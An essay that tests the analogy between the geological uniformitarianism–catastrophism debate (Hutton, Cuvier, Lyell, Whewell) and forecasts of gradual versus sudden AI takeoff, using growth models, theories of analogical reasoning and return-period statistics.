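# Uniformitarianism, catastrophism and the question of gradual or sudden AI risk

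## The two debates and how an analogy between them can be tested

Uniformitarianism and catastrophism are rival accounts of how the Earth acquired its present form. Uniformitarians explain its mountains, valleys and layered rocks by causes still at work, such as rivers, volcanoes and the slow rise and fall of land. Catastrophists hold that much of it was shaped by events far more violent than any in human experience. Geologists began to argue over this in the 1780s and have since settled parts of the argument with evidence. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar argument about whether the abilities of AI systems, and the harm those systems may do, will grow along visible trends or jump. Does the history of the geological argument help with the one about AI?

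Accounts of the geological dispute usually start with James Hutton, a Scottish naturalist who described an Earth that endlessly wears down and rebuilds itself, and Charles Lyell, whose *Principles of Geology* (1830–1833) made the case for slow causes to a wide public. Lyell accepted that earthquakes and floods happen. *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences* (Romano, 2015) explains that he opposed the idea that short periods of worldwide convulsion had caused most geological change. Opponents such as William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who coined the names for both sides, thought the rocks might well record such periods. Geologists today attribute a great deal to slow causes, and most also accept that a giant body from space struck the Earth about 66 million years ago, around the time of a mass extinction.

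The AI dispute concerns what happens once machines can do the work of the people who build them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, describe three positions. Some forecasters expect gradual change, in which AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then enormously, and people see each advance at work before the next one arrives. Others expect a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, to compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Still others expect limits on hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress, so that a decade or more could separate AI that does all its own research from AI far beyond human ability. Some writers call the opposing sides gradualists and catastrophists, which can mislead because someone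 who expects gradual progress may still expect it to end in disaster. Dresow (2024) notes that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin had earlier used the geological debate to criticize Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences change.

### Speed and continuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters measure its speed in different ways. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used clock time. His slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Sarma and colleagues point out that this "slow" takeoff is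 distinguished by its continuity rather than its speed.

Progress is fast if it takes little time and continuous if it has no jumps. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step that delivers many years' worth of progress at the earlier trend. The difference shows up clearly in a simple growth model that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, present as part of a safety plan from Google DeepMind. AI systems do their own software research on a fixed stock of computers. If A is the efficiency of the software, then

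dA/dt = k · A^γ

where k is a constant, and γ rises with the payoff from extra research effort and falls as new ideas get harder to find. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose γ is 2, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year. A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years, and 100 less than eleven months after that. Yet A passes through every value on the way, and nobody could point to a jump.

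Whether γ exceeds 1 for AI research is unsettled. In computer chess, where the data are best, the estimate that Shah and colleagues cite is below 1. In computer vision and several other fields, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also omits researchers' need for experiments as well as ideas, which makes its growth estimates too high, and the growth in computing power, which makes them too low.

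The DeepMind plan depends on the distinction between speed and continuity. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability will not jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually, but they do not assume any limit on how quickly it may grow in calendar time. Continuity would let developers test their safeguards on each generation of systems and correct mistakes before the next, though acceleration could leave them very little time to do so.

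A smooth cause can also have an abrupt effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium produces an average of 0.99 new ones, a thousand neutrons will dwindle to nothing within a thousand generations, but at an average of 1.01 they will grow to about 21 million. A little more uranium makes the difference, and the physics stays the same. Calling AI progress continuous therefore means little without specifying whether that refers to computing power, ability or effect on the world.

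### The four uniformities

The term "uniformitarianism" also caused geologists trouble because it covered several claims. In 1972 the historian Martin Rudwick identified four separate claims in Lyell's *Principles*. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould used the list in *Time's Arrow, Time's Cycle* (1987) and distinguished claims about method from claims about the world. Each of the four corresponds to a different question about AI.

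| Uniformity of | Claim about the Earth | Gould's division | Question about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Natural laws are constant. | Method | Do the same physical and mathematical limits bind future systems? |
| Process | The same kinds of cause operate throughout. | Method | Will larger training runs and research on better methods go on being what improves AI? |
| Rate | Change is slow and steady. | The world | Will they improve it at the same pace? |
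| State | The Earth has no overall direction of change. | The world | Will the relation between people and AI stay roughly as it is? |

The analogy is somewhat strained in the last row. Lyell thought the Earth changed without any overall direction, but nobody thinks this about AI ability, so the question has to be about the society around the machines instead.

Gould had first made the distinction in a simpler form in 1965. "Methodological" uniformitarianism was the assumption that natural laws do not vary, and "substantive" uniformitarianism was the theory that natural processes run at uniform rates. A geologist has to assume constant laws before treating a rock as evidence of anything, whereas how fast mountains rose is an empirical question. Gould accused Lyell of winning acceptance for his substantive claims by tying them to principles of method that no scientist would reject. Dresow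 (2026), in *Lyell, interrupted*, finds this partly wrong, because Lyell's abler readers saw the difference at once. Lyell's friend Roderick Murchison accepted constant laws and reasoning from the present to the past, but still maintained that the rocks recorded causes much more intense than any that people had witnessed.

People discussing AI can easily make the slide that Gould described. Researchers speak of "scaling laws", measured regularities in how a model improves as developers train it with more computing power and data. According to Sarma and colleagues, these have held over several orders of magnitude. But they describe a process and its results, and they could fail without any law of nature changing, so they are not laws in the sense of the table's top row. Even if the process continues, its rate may change. In the growth model with γ above 1, for example, a single equation holds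 throughout while the pace of change rises without limit.

Gould counted the uniformity of process as a matter of method and treated it as much the same as actualism, the practice of explaining the past by processes observable today, without assuming that they always ran at today's rate. Romano treats it as a claim that evidence can refute, and thinks evidence has partly refuted it. Living things now shape the atmosphere and the sediments, which could not happen before life existed. The laws of chemistry were the same then, but the ingredients were arranged differently, and a different arrangement can amount to a different process. Romano finds that only one of the four uniformities, the constancy of law, holds fully.

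This seems to be a familiar problem in AI forecasting. Computers, data and research may all continue, but once AI systems do most of the research, the arrangement is no longer the one that produced the trends forecasters extend.

In both debates, agreeing on terms does not end the argument. In *Uniformitarianism Re-Examined, or the Present is the Key to the Past* (2023), Dresow argues that geologists dispute uniformitarianism partly because the word has several meanings, but also because they disagree about substantive questions. Sarma and colleagues observe that even when AI forecasters agree on definitions, have similar training, work for the same employer and study the same evidence, they often disagree widely about how soon powerful AI will come and how dangerous it will be.

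### When an analogy supports its conclusion

In an argument from analogy, we know that two things are alike in some respects and that one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual vocabulary, which dates back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and was built on by the philosopher Mary Hesse in 1966. The known likenesses are called the positive analogy, and the known differences are called the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the better-known case that may or may not have a counterpart in the other.

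The positive analogy between geology and AI includes the fact that, in both debates, people argue about changes larger than any in their short record of observations. The negative analogy includes the fact that AI developers read forecasts and may change course in response, while geological processes are unaffected by forecasts. It is not yet known whether a few large steps account for most of the total change in AI, as they do for some geological processes, so this question belongs to the neutral analogy.

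Counting similarities does little to test an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the similarities and the feature in question, and ruled out any analogy in which a known difference removes something essential to that connection. Physicists once modeled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that the quantity of heat does not stay constant, as the quantity of a fluid does, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard. But requiring a known cause is too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid"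 of the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. His prediction was reasonable even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the core of Hesse's but is less strict. The person making the argument must state the link, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the conclusion in the better-known case. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the other case, and no critical difference between the cases that would rule it out.

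One bad argument to test is that geologists who trusted in gradual change were wrong about giant impacts, so forecasters who trust in gradual AI progress will be wrong too. If the geologists were wrong because rocks from space sometimes hit the Earth, the argument fails, because AI has nothing that corresponds. A better version is based on how short the records are. Giant impacts have a very long return period (the average time between events of at least a given size), and human records are far shorter, so the lack of such an impact in the records was weak evidence against one. The record of AI progress is short too. This version states a link between the two cases, but it still needs a reason to think that jumps in AI would come as impacts do, as rare members of a long series of events.

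The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad. He thinks whether an analogy holds depends on particular facts about the things compared. Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight because shadows form there in the same way as on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves most analogies without useful criteria, since the shared fact is often what is in doubt. The objection is fair and applies to AI, but Norton's view is still a useful caution against trying to settle a question about AI from the history of geology alone.

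Bartha's conditions, with Norton's caution added, come down to three questions for any lesson that someone draws from geology:

1. What connected the shared features to the outcome in the geological case?
2. What facts about AI suggest that the same connection holds there?
3. Does a known difference break the connection, above all the fact that people build AI, choose its pace and respond to forecasts about it?

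### Three uses of a historical comparison

The purpose of the comparison determines how good the answers have to be. An argument that AI progress will probably have catastrophes because the Earth had them uses the comparison as evidence for an outcome, so it needs a satisfactory answer to every question.

A comparison can also suggest hypotheses, and it needs much less support for that purpose. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify testing it against a large number of facts. Geology might likewise prompt forecasters to look for thresholds in AI progress, or for rare large steps among many small ones. They would need data on AI to determine whether these exist.

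The comparison can also be a warning about errors of reasoning, such as mistaking a rule of method for a discovery about the world, or a short record for a complete one. Used this way, it compares how people reason about rocks and software, so it hardly matters whether rocks and software are alike. But it requires evidence that AI forecasters make the error, as well as evidence that geologists once did.

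Analogies can also mislead. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists searched the lines in atomic spectra for harmonic patterns because they thought the lines were like the notes of tuning forks. Quantum theory later explained the lines quite differently. Forecasters who sort every AI result into "gradual" or "sudden" could similarly misread results that are both, such as a smooth rise in ability that has an abrupt effect.

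## Hutton, Cuvier and the evidence for slow and sudden change, 1785 to 1830

In *Theory of the Earth*, which the Royal Society of Edinburgh heard in 1785 and printed in 1788, Hutton began with a problem familiar to farmers. Plants need soil, which is broken-down rock, and running water steadily carries it to the sea. The breakdown of rock that makes land fertile therefore also destroys it, and without some means of making new land the continents would eventually disappear. Hutton had farmed in Berwickshire, in southeast Scotland, and *Classic Rock Tours 1. Hutton's Unconformity at Siccar Point, Scotland* (Kerr, 2018) repeats the tradition that his ideas about the Earth started there.

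### How Hutton explained the land

Hutton observed that most rocks consist of the remains of older things. Limestone and marble contain shells and coral, so they must have formed under the sea, even where they now lie high in the Alps or the Andes. Sandstone consists of grains that moving water wore from earlier stone, as it still does on beaches. He thought that, granite aside, at least nine tenths of the visible land had formed on the seabed from such material.

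An earlier land must have supplied the fragments, and plants grew on it. Hutton owned a piece of fossil wood bored by the sea-worms that eat ships' hulls. The tree had grown on dry land and then ended up in the sea, while the material of the present land was still collecting on the bottom.

Hutton then had to explain how loose sediment became hard rock. Many naturalists, known as Neptunists, believed that rocks had crystallized out of water. Hutton objected that the gaps between buried grains are already full of water. To harden the sediment, more water would have to carry dissolved minerals in, leave them behind and then drain away. Flint, feldspar and metals also fill such gaps, and he knew of no way for water alone to dissolve them. He concluded that heat had softened and fused the sediment.

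Limestone was a problem for Hutton's theory because it gives off gas and turns to quicklime when heated in a kiln. Hutton argued that the weight of rock and sea above would hold the gas in. Sir James Hall, a young landowner and chemist, later tested this by heating minerals in sealed gun barrels and, as Kerr recounts, turned limestone into marble without losing the gas. Hutton still overstated the role of heat, since geologists now think that pressure and water-deposited minerals hardened most sandstones.

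Hutton also used heat to explain how the land had risen. Sediment settles in flat, continuous layers, but in many places the layers are now tilted, folded or upright. A fall in sea level could not have done this, and the water would have had nowhere to go. Hutton therefore proposed that hot matter had expanded under the seabed "with amazing force" and pushed it up. Volcanoes showed that such heat still existed. Around Edinburgh he also found thick sheets of whinstone, a dark rock that had plainly forced its way between other layers while molten.

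The new land wears away in turn, and its debris becomes the material of later land. Since the debris must be on the seabed before any land can rise, Hutton reasoned that the present continents came from the land before last. He wanted to know how long each of these three successive worlds had lasted. He compared ancient descriptions of Mediterranean coasts with the coasts of his own day, but the strait between Italy and Sicily seemed no wider than in Roman times, and two thousand years of records were too short to measure the wear. He could only say that destroying a continent took an indefinite time, and he ended with the words "no vestige of a beginning,--no prospect of an end".

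### What the rocks at Siccar Point show

In June 1788 Hutton went by boat along the coast east of Edinburgh with Hall and John Playfair, a mathematician. At Siccar Point, a headland, they found beds of grey sandstone standing almost on end, with gently sloping beds of red sandstone lying across their worn tops. Geologists call a surface where younger layers rest on eroded older ones an unconformity. Just above the unconformity was a thin layer of rubble that included pieces of the grey rock. Most of these pieces still had sharp corners, so Hutton inferred that they had not traveled far.

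The rocks record a series of events:

1. Sand and mud settled in flat layers on a seabed and hardened.
2. Movements of the Earth folded the layers, turned them on end and raised them.
3. Weather and running water wore them down and cut gullies into them.
4. Gravel and red sand buried the worn surface and hardened too.
5. Further movements raised and tilted both sets of rock, and the sea began to wear them away.

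The order of the steps is secure because water cannot break sharp pieces from a rock that has not yet hardened, or lay flat beds across upright ones before something has turned them upright. The length of time must be inferred from the rate of erosion. If erosion then was even roughly as slow as on the coasts Hutton had studied, the third step alone would have taken far longer than the 6,000 years that biblical chronology allowed for the Earth's whole history. According to Kerr, fossils now date the grey rock to between 444 and 428 million years ago and the red rock to about 370 million, which leaves a gap of roughly 60 to 75 million years.

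Kerr argues that Hutton's visit to Siccar Point was a test of his theory, because he had already presented it and had seen two other unconformities, on the island of Arran and at Jedburgh. Popular accounts sometimes describe the visit instead as the moment when Hutton realized how old the Earth was. The test was very persuasive, and Playfair wrote that the mind grew "giddy by looking so far into the abyss of time".

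But the rocks do not show how fast the folding happened. The Geological Society describes the site as evidence of both a convulsion that twisted the rocks upward and immense ages of slow wear. In parts of England, steeply tilted beds of coal lie beneath flatter beds of rubble in a similar arrangement. *History of the Inductive Sciences*, by Whewell, reports that many geologists took this as proof of a violent catastrophe between two periods of calm. But when geologists followed the beds into Yorkshire, Durham and Cumberland, they found the lower group passing gradually into the upper one, without the break seen elsewhere.

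A large difference between two published AI systems does not prove that there was a jump, because a laboratory may have built intermediate versions without publishing them.

### What Hutton did not claim, and why he thought the Earth had a purpose

Hutton seems to have preferred gradual change without making his theory depend on it. He denied any need for a violent effort that would "produce a great event in little time", since nature has as much time as it needs. But he did not say that the Earth changes at a constant rate. "We are not to limit nature with the uniformity of an equable progression," he wrote, although calculations have to assume one. He also allowed that whole stretches of land might sink at once.

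In the 1830s, Whewell noted that Hutton had traced many rocks to causes still at work, but had never asserted that the forces that raise continents were of the same order as those in present-day earthquakes. They could be the same in kind but much stronger. Whewell added that Hutton's belief in uniformity came more from analogies with other subjects, such as the regular motions of the planets, than from measuring how much the Earth was changing in his own time. Charles Lyell drew on Hutton for a much stricter doctrine.

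Hutton did not claim that the Earth had existed forever. As Kerr points out, Hutton wrote in his 1785 summary that the world has no beginning or end "with respect to human observation". His critics ignored this qualification and accused him of atheism. He was a deist, who believed in a creator but saw no divine intervention in the everyday workings of the Earth.

Hutton's theory relied heavily on the idea that the Earth was designed. He called the globe a machine "evidently made for man" and thought volcanoes served to release surplus heat and so prevent worse earthquakes. He reasoned that a wisely made world would not let its land wash away for good, so he expected to find some power of renewal before he had presented any evidence for one. He admitted that if careful inquiry found no such power, people would have reason to doubt the wisdom of the design.

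Hutton's fossil wood, tilted layers and whinstone are evidence for earlier land and for uplift whether or not the Earth was designed for a purpose. His claim that there will always be about the right amount of land for living things is much less secure without that purpose, because he had no measurements of how fast land was rising or wearing away. His idea that the Earth goes through its cycles without any overall direction owed a good deal to his belief that its maker intended it to stay habitable.

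### Cuvier's fossils and the Paris basin

Hutton knew much more about rocks than fossils. The geologist Archibald Geikie remarked in 1882 that Hutton and his friends wrote as if the past consisted of two great ages, and had no idea of the long series of fossil-bearing formations later workers would find. Hutton thought that the ancient seas had probably contained every species that lives in the sea today. On that view, fossils could show that an earlier world had existed, but not that it had been very different.

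Georges Cuvier, an anatomist in Paris, showed that some species had gone extinct by comparing the fossil bones of large four-footed animals with the skeletons of living ones. The preface to an 1827 English edition of his work summarizes his answer to the objection that a fossil elephant was just an ordinary elephant altered by climate. Varieties within a living species differ only within certain limits, and the fossil animals differed from living ones by much more than that, so they were separate species. Quadrupeds were especially good evidence of extinction because explorers would probably have noticed a living mammoth, whereas an unknown shellfish might survive in the deep sea.

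Extinction alone does not prove a sudden change, since a species can dwindle over thousands of years. Cuvier based his case for sudden change partly on the rocks around Paris, which he studied with the geologist Alexandre Brongniart. Beds containing freshwater shells alternate there with beds containing sea shells, so the sea must have covered the area and withdrawn more than once. Cuvier saw abrupt boundaries between the beds and inferred abrupt events, which he called revolutions. He also pointed to animals found frozen in Siberia with their flesh and skin intact, since they would have rotted if the cold had come on slowly.

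Cuvier examined the effects of rain, rivers, the sea and volcanoes, and judged these ordinary causes too weak to have produced what he saw. In Whewell's account, he concluded that the revolutions broke "the thread of induction", meaning that one could no longer reason step by step from present causes to past ones.

Cuvier read good evidence literally, taking sharp changes in the rocks to be sharp changes in the world. To explain the same beds by slow change, a geologist had to assume that long periods had left no deposit or that later erosion had removed it. That is often what happened, but it was an extra assumption, and Cuvier had some reason to distrust it. His own assumption, that the record around Paris was nearly complete, turned out to be weaker. He was still right about extinction, and Hutton's picture of an unchanging animal world was wrong.

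Cuvier's method also had more in common with Hutton's than the labels suggest. He wrote that the events nearest to our own time offered the best hope of finding traces of ancient events and their causes. He wanted geology to have its own Newton. Martin Rudwick, in *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes*, quotes his ambition of "bursting the limits of time" by reconstructing a reliable history of the Earth before there were people. Rudwick thinks this was arguably a more important legacy than the catastrophes. Grandchamp likewise treats catastrophism, which Cuvier did not invent, as only one part of Cuvier's attempt to build a rational theory of the Earth.

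Cuvier's theory was not a defense of scripture. He described several revolutions separated by long quiet periods, most of them before human beings existed, whereas Genesis describes one short, worldwide flood. He thought that animals from unaffected regions had moved into the emptied land, so he needed no new act of creation after each revolution.

### Buckland's flood

British readers often got a different impression. Cuvier's essay appeared in English in 1813 with notes by Robert Jameson, an Edinburgh professor, who connected the latest of Cuvier's revolutions with Noah's flood. William Buckland, who taught geology at Oxford, spent much of his early career trying to prove the connection. This school of thought, diluvialism, attributed gravel, scattered boulders and the mud in caves to Noah's flood. Buckland often cited Cuvier, but he needed a brief, worldwide flood, and Cuvier had described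 a long one that covered a limited area.

Buckland, the best-known flood geologist in Britain, was nevertheless a careful observer. His most famous site was a cave at Kirkdale in Yorkshire, which workmen broke into in 1821 and found full of bones, including those of hyenas, elephants and rhinoceroses. Buckland noticed that something had gnawed the bones, and he compared the marks with those that a captive hyena left on ox bones. He concluded that hyenas had lived in Yorkshire and had dragged their food into the cave, though it would have been easier to say that the flood had swept the bones in from the tropics. He thus used the behaviour of a living animal to explain most of the site, and attributed only the layer of mud on top to the flood.

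Buckland eventually gave up the flood explanation as well. The Swiss naturalist Louis Agassiz showed him in the Alps what glaciers do to a landscape, and Buckland accepted that ice had moved much of the material he had attributed to water.

### Playfair and Hall

The main argument against great floods was in print before Buckland began work. Hutton wrote so obscurely that few people read him, but after his death Playfair restated the theory clearly in *Illustrations of the Huttonian Theory of the Earth* (1802). Playfair also examined the hypothesis of a "debacle", a huge torrent that had supposedly carved the valleys and carried boulders far from their source.

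He pointed out that many valleys run down both sides of a ridge or spread out from a center, and a single torrent cannot flow in every direction at once. Rain and melting snow running downhill would produce this pattern. One valley beside Mont Blanc drains through an opening in the middle of its side. A single torrent could not have cut both the valley and the opening, because they run in different directions.

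He posed a dilemma for anyone who thought a torrent had carried the boulders. If the land was as uneven then as it is now, the torrent would have dropped them at the first deep valley. If the land was smooth enough for a torrent to carry boulders across it, ordinary causes could have moved them too, without a torrent.

Playfair also said what would change his mind. A hill of broken stones thrown together like rubbish, neither rounded into gravel nor sorted into layers, would need some cause beyond ordinary wear. He believed nobody had found such a hill, though glaciers leave heaps that match his description quite well. His test could have ruled out rivers, but it could not have distinguished a flood from glaciers, which neither side was giving enough weight.

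Playfair ended the discussion by admitting that "a zealous friend of Dr Hutton's theory", apparently Hall, had lately come out in favor of the debacle. Hall recalled, in a passage quoted by Geikie (1905), that he had at first rejected Hutton's system entirely and that it took three years of almost daily argument with Hutton to bring him round. His experiments then gave the theory some of its best support. But Hall thought that the seabed had risen in sudden jolts, each of which sent an enormous wave over the land. He could believe this and remain a Huttonian because Hutton had explained what raised the continents without saying how quickly they rose.

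## Lyell's case for uniform rates and its critics, 1830 to 1869

Charles Lyell answered the question Hutton had left open by arguing in *Principles of Geology* that land had always risen much as it rises now, through earthquakes and volcanoes no stronger than those in historical records. Most geologists already explained old rocks by familiar causes. Chancellor (2021), in *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology*, explains that Lyell differed from almost all of them in insisting that those causes had never been stronger.

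### Time and present causes

Lyell thought earlier observers saw evidence of violent change in the rocks because they underestimated how long the changes had taken. In *Principles of Geology*, he asked readers to imagine someone who studied two thousand years of a nation's history believing it had all happened in one hundred. Armies would seem to gather only to be destroyed, and cities to be built only to fall into ruin. A geologist who assumed that changes lasting millions of years had taken only thousands would also see upheaval everywhere, even while reasoning correctly from that assumption.

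The opposite mistake, which Lyell took much less care to guard against, is to spread events over too much time. Someone who spread a hundred years of war over two thousand would think the country had been fairly peaceful.

Lyell also had to show that present causes were strong enough to have formed the rocks, because he followed a standard, going back to Newton, that a cause must be both real and adequate to its effect. The first two volumes of *Principles* therefore describe what rivers, seas, volcanoes, earthquakes and living things do today, and the third uses them to explain the rocks.

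One of Lyell's best examples was a ruined Roman market at Pozzuoli, near Naples. Its columns are about 12 meters tall. The lowest 4 meters were smooth when he saw them in 1828, but sea creatures had bored holes in the next 3. The land must have sunk until the sea covered the bored section, while volcanic debris protected the bases, and then risen again. All this had happened within about sixteen centuries, and gently enough to leave the columns standing.

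Lyell also had evidence against great floods. The French geologist Léonce Élie de Beaumont believed that mountain chains had risen suddenly and sent huge waves across the land. But some extinct volcanoes in central France and Catalonia still had fresh-looking cones, which such a wave would have damaged. The cones were evidence against any recent flood in those districts, though not against floods before the volcanoes formed.

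### The young limestone of Sicily

In 1828 Lyell traveled south through Italy, comparing fossil shells with living ones. The share of extinct species fell as he went. Whewell reports that Lyell found shells 2,000 feet above the sea on the island of Ischia, all from species still living in the Mediterranean.

The Val di Noto, in southeastern Sicily, surprised Lyell more. There he saw a very thick limestone full of recent shells, lying on clay that contained well-preserved Mediterranean species. Regular beds of hard limestone usually suggested great age, but he recalled that this idea "vanished at once" from his mind. He liked to speculate about how differently geology might have developed if people had first studied it in nearby Catania.

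Lyell used the volcano Etna to gauge how many years were involved. Etna stands on limestone whose fossils mostly belong to species still alive, so the whole mountain is younger than rocks that are themselves geologically young. Historical records show how little a single eruption adds to it. Building Etna at that rate would take an immense time, and that time would cover only the latest part of the Earth's history.

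This was a strong argument for a very old Earth but a weaker one for uniform rates. The shells showed that the limestone had risen recently, but not whether ten thousand small earthquakes or a few enormous ones had raised it.

### Missing layers

Lyell also had to explain why fossils often change abruptly from one layer to the next. He compared the rocks to buried cities at the foot of Vesuvius. Someone who dug up a Greek city with an Italian one above it might conclude that the people had suddenly changed their language, but finding a Roman city between them would show that this was wrong. The timing of eruptions is unrelated to changes in language, so the buried cities preserve only scattered moments in a gradual history. Lyell argued that sediment likewise collects in places unrelated to when species appear or die out.

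Constant Prévost, a French geologist, had already weakened Cuvier's case for sudden revolutions around Paris by showing that a gulf or estuary of changing depth and saltiness could account for the alternating beds there. Cuvier had also thought that only a catastrophe could explain the loss of so many mammals and birds. Lyell replied that only about 3 percent of the fossil shell species in those beds were still alive, and that the others could have disappeared one at a time if the beds were old enough.

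With Gérard Paul Deshayes, an expert on shells, Lyell worked out what share of the species in each group of rocks was still living. The share was 90 to 95 percent in the youngest group, 35 to 50 percent in the next, about 18 percent in the Miocene and about 3 percent in the Eocene. He used these percentages to measure the time between the groups, assuming that species appeared and died out at a steady rate.

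But the clock gave Lyell a badly wrong result at the base of these rocks, which geologists then called Tertiary. The older Secondary rocks below had almost entirely different fossils. Since it had taken the whole Tertiary for nearly all the present species to replace earlier ones, Lyell concluded that the layers recording the change were missing and that the gap must be at least as long as the Tertiary. Geologists now place the mass extinction of 66 million years ago at this boundary.

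Lyell was right that gaps in the geological record can make slow change look abrupt, and later studies have measured many of these gaps. But he mistakenly assumed a steady rate of change and used it to calculate the size of each gap, so he would have interpreted any sudden extinction, however large, as missing time.

### The steady state and the return of the iguanodon

Lyell thought volcanoes and earthquakes built up land as fast as water wore it down, and that climates varied around an average. He knew that Europe had once been much warmer, but he rejected the common explanation that the whole Earth had been cooling. He thought instead that a region warmed when sea replaced land and cooled when land replaced sea.

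The warmth could therefore return. Lyell imagined a "great year", an irregular cycle perhaps millions of years long, and expected suitable forms of life to come back with each warm season. Today in Science History's *Iguanodon Quotes* reprints the passage, in which iguanodons return to the woods, ichthyosaurs to the sea and pterodactyls to groves of tree ferns, while turtles lay eggs on beaches where walruses now sleep.

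The geologist Henry De la Beche replied with a cartoon. In it, a "Professor Ichthyosaur" lectures other reptiles on a fossil human skull and remarks that the creature must have struggled to find food with such feeble teeth.

Drawing on Lyell's private notebooks, Chancellor argues that Lyell wanted a world without progress because he feared that human beings had evolved from animals. If the fossil record showed an advance from fish to mammals, evolution would be a natural explanation. Moynihan connects Lyell's idea that extinct animals could return to a much older belief that whatever is possible in nature will eventually happen, which made extinction seem temporary.

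Lyell argued that the apparent progress was an illusion caused by poor preservation, and predicted that mammals would turn up in much older rocks. Cuvier had identified an opossum-like jaw from the age of reptiles, which gave Lyell some support. In the 1850 edition of *Principles*, Lyell also pointed out that most fossil-bearing rocks formed under the sea, where the bones of land animals seldom end up. This could explain why old mammal fossils were scarce, but it did little to explain why fish, reptiles and mammals had become common in that order.

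By the late 1850s Lyell admitted in his notebooks that extinction must apply to people as it did to other animals. He fully accepted evolution in the tenth edition of *Principles*, which meant giving up his own claim of uniformity of state, at least for living things.

### Constant laws and constant strength

Adam Sedgwick, who taught Darwin geology at Cambridge, attacked the logic of Lyell's theory in his 1831 presidential address to the Geological Society. He agreed that the laws of matter do not change, but said their results depend on how matter is combined. Dresow quotes him accusing Lyell of assuming that nature had never brought together any elements "which we ourselves have not seen combined". Sedgwick thought this assumption limited nature by "the poverty of our own knowledge".

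Murchison, who had traveled with Lyell for part of the 1828 tour, thought the more intense causes had acted only "at intervals", so he could accept long periods of quiet change between them.

Lyell invited the objection by failing to distinguish laws from causes. In his history of science, people had once treated eclipses, earthquakes and floods as prodigies and had gradually learned that fixed laws governed them. This is a good reason to reject miracles, but not to reject a very large earthquake, which obeys the same laws as a small one. As late as 1850, the preface to Lyell's *Principles* described the Earth's history as "one continuous series of events governed by uniform laws", which Sedgwick could have accepted without agreeing with Lyell about rates.

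Sedgwick's warning about unfamiliar causes also proved fair. Carl Linnaeus and others had reported that land around the Baltic was slowly emerging from the sea. This was the kind of slow change Lyell's theory favored, but he made fun of the idea because he thought earthquakes raised land, and the region had no known earthquakes. A few years later he saw the evidence for himself and changed his mind, and the 1850 edition of *Principles* uses the Baltic as an example of gradual uplift.

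Both sides accepted the uniformity of law, so this objection did not affect it. The uniformity of process became less certain, because new combinations of matter might act in new ways. Sedgwick and Murchison had not shown that the uniformity of rate was false, but Lyell could no longer defend it by appealing to constant laws and needed measurements instead.

### Whewell and the length of human experience

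Whewell, who gave the uniformitarians and catastrophists their names in a largely favorable review of *Principles* in 1832, doubted that anyone had watched the Earth long enough to make such measurements. He conceded that geologists should not invent catastrophes, but he thought they should infer the strength of past causes from their effects, and that a preference for weak causes could mislead them as much as a preference for strong ones. The Alps were evidence of the forces that had raised them, just as Etna was evidence of the forces that had built it, so he saw no reason for the smaller case to set the scale for the larger.

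Whewell argued that a long span of time could not settle whether geological change had been gradual. Ten thousand earthquakes might be able to tip a mountain chain on end, but if the rocks showed that it had tipped suddenly, a geologist should say so. Whewell compared this with Newton's first attempt to explain the Moon's motion by gravity, which did not match the observed motion because Newton had the wrong measurements. It would have been absurd, he thought, to praise Newton for ignoring the mismatch on the ground that gravity was a familiar cause.

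Whewell's best argument was about averages. Uniformitarians admitted that earthquakes and eruptions come irregularly, so "uniform" had to mean uniform on average over cycles of violence and rest. Whewell saw no reason to think that human experience covered more than one cycle, or that people had observed for long enough "to obtain the average of forces which are changing through immeasurable time".

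Modern statistics can put numbers on this. If events of a certain size happen at random with a return period of T years, the chance of seeing none in N years is

P(none) = e^(−N/T)

Suppose people have kept useful records for 3,000 years. If a kind of event happens once every 1,000 years on average, the chance that the records contain none is about 5 percent, so finding none would be good evidence that such events are rarer than that. If it happens once every 100,000 years on average, the chance is about 97 percent, so finding none would be almost no evidence that they are rarer still.

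The argument shows that Lyell could not rule out a catastrophe by pointing to recorded history, though it does not show that any took place. He could appeal to the rocks, which cover far more time, but his own argument about missing layers implied that they were an unreliable record of sudden events.

Whewell also suggested that the entire history of the world might be "one cycle, yet unfinished". In that case, no long-run average would exist. AI research that keeps speeding itself up would raise the same difficulty.

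### Kelvin's age of the Earth

In the 1860s the criticism came from physicists, chiefly William Thomson of Glasgow, who later became Lord Kelvin. He accused British geology of being "in direct opposition to the principles of Natural Philosophy", meaning physics. Archibald Geikie recalled in *Age of the Earth* that geologists had disagreed about the length of the past without giving the disagreement much weight, until physicists told them to reform.

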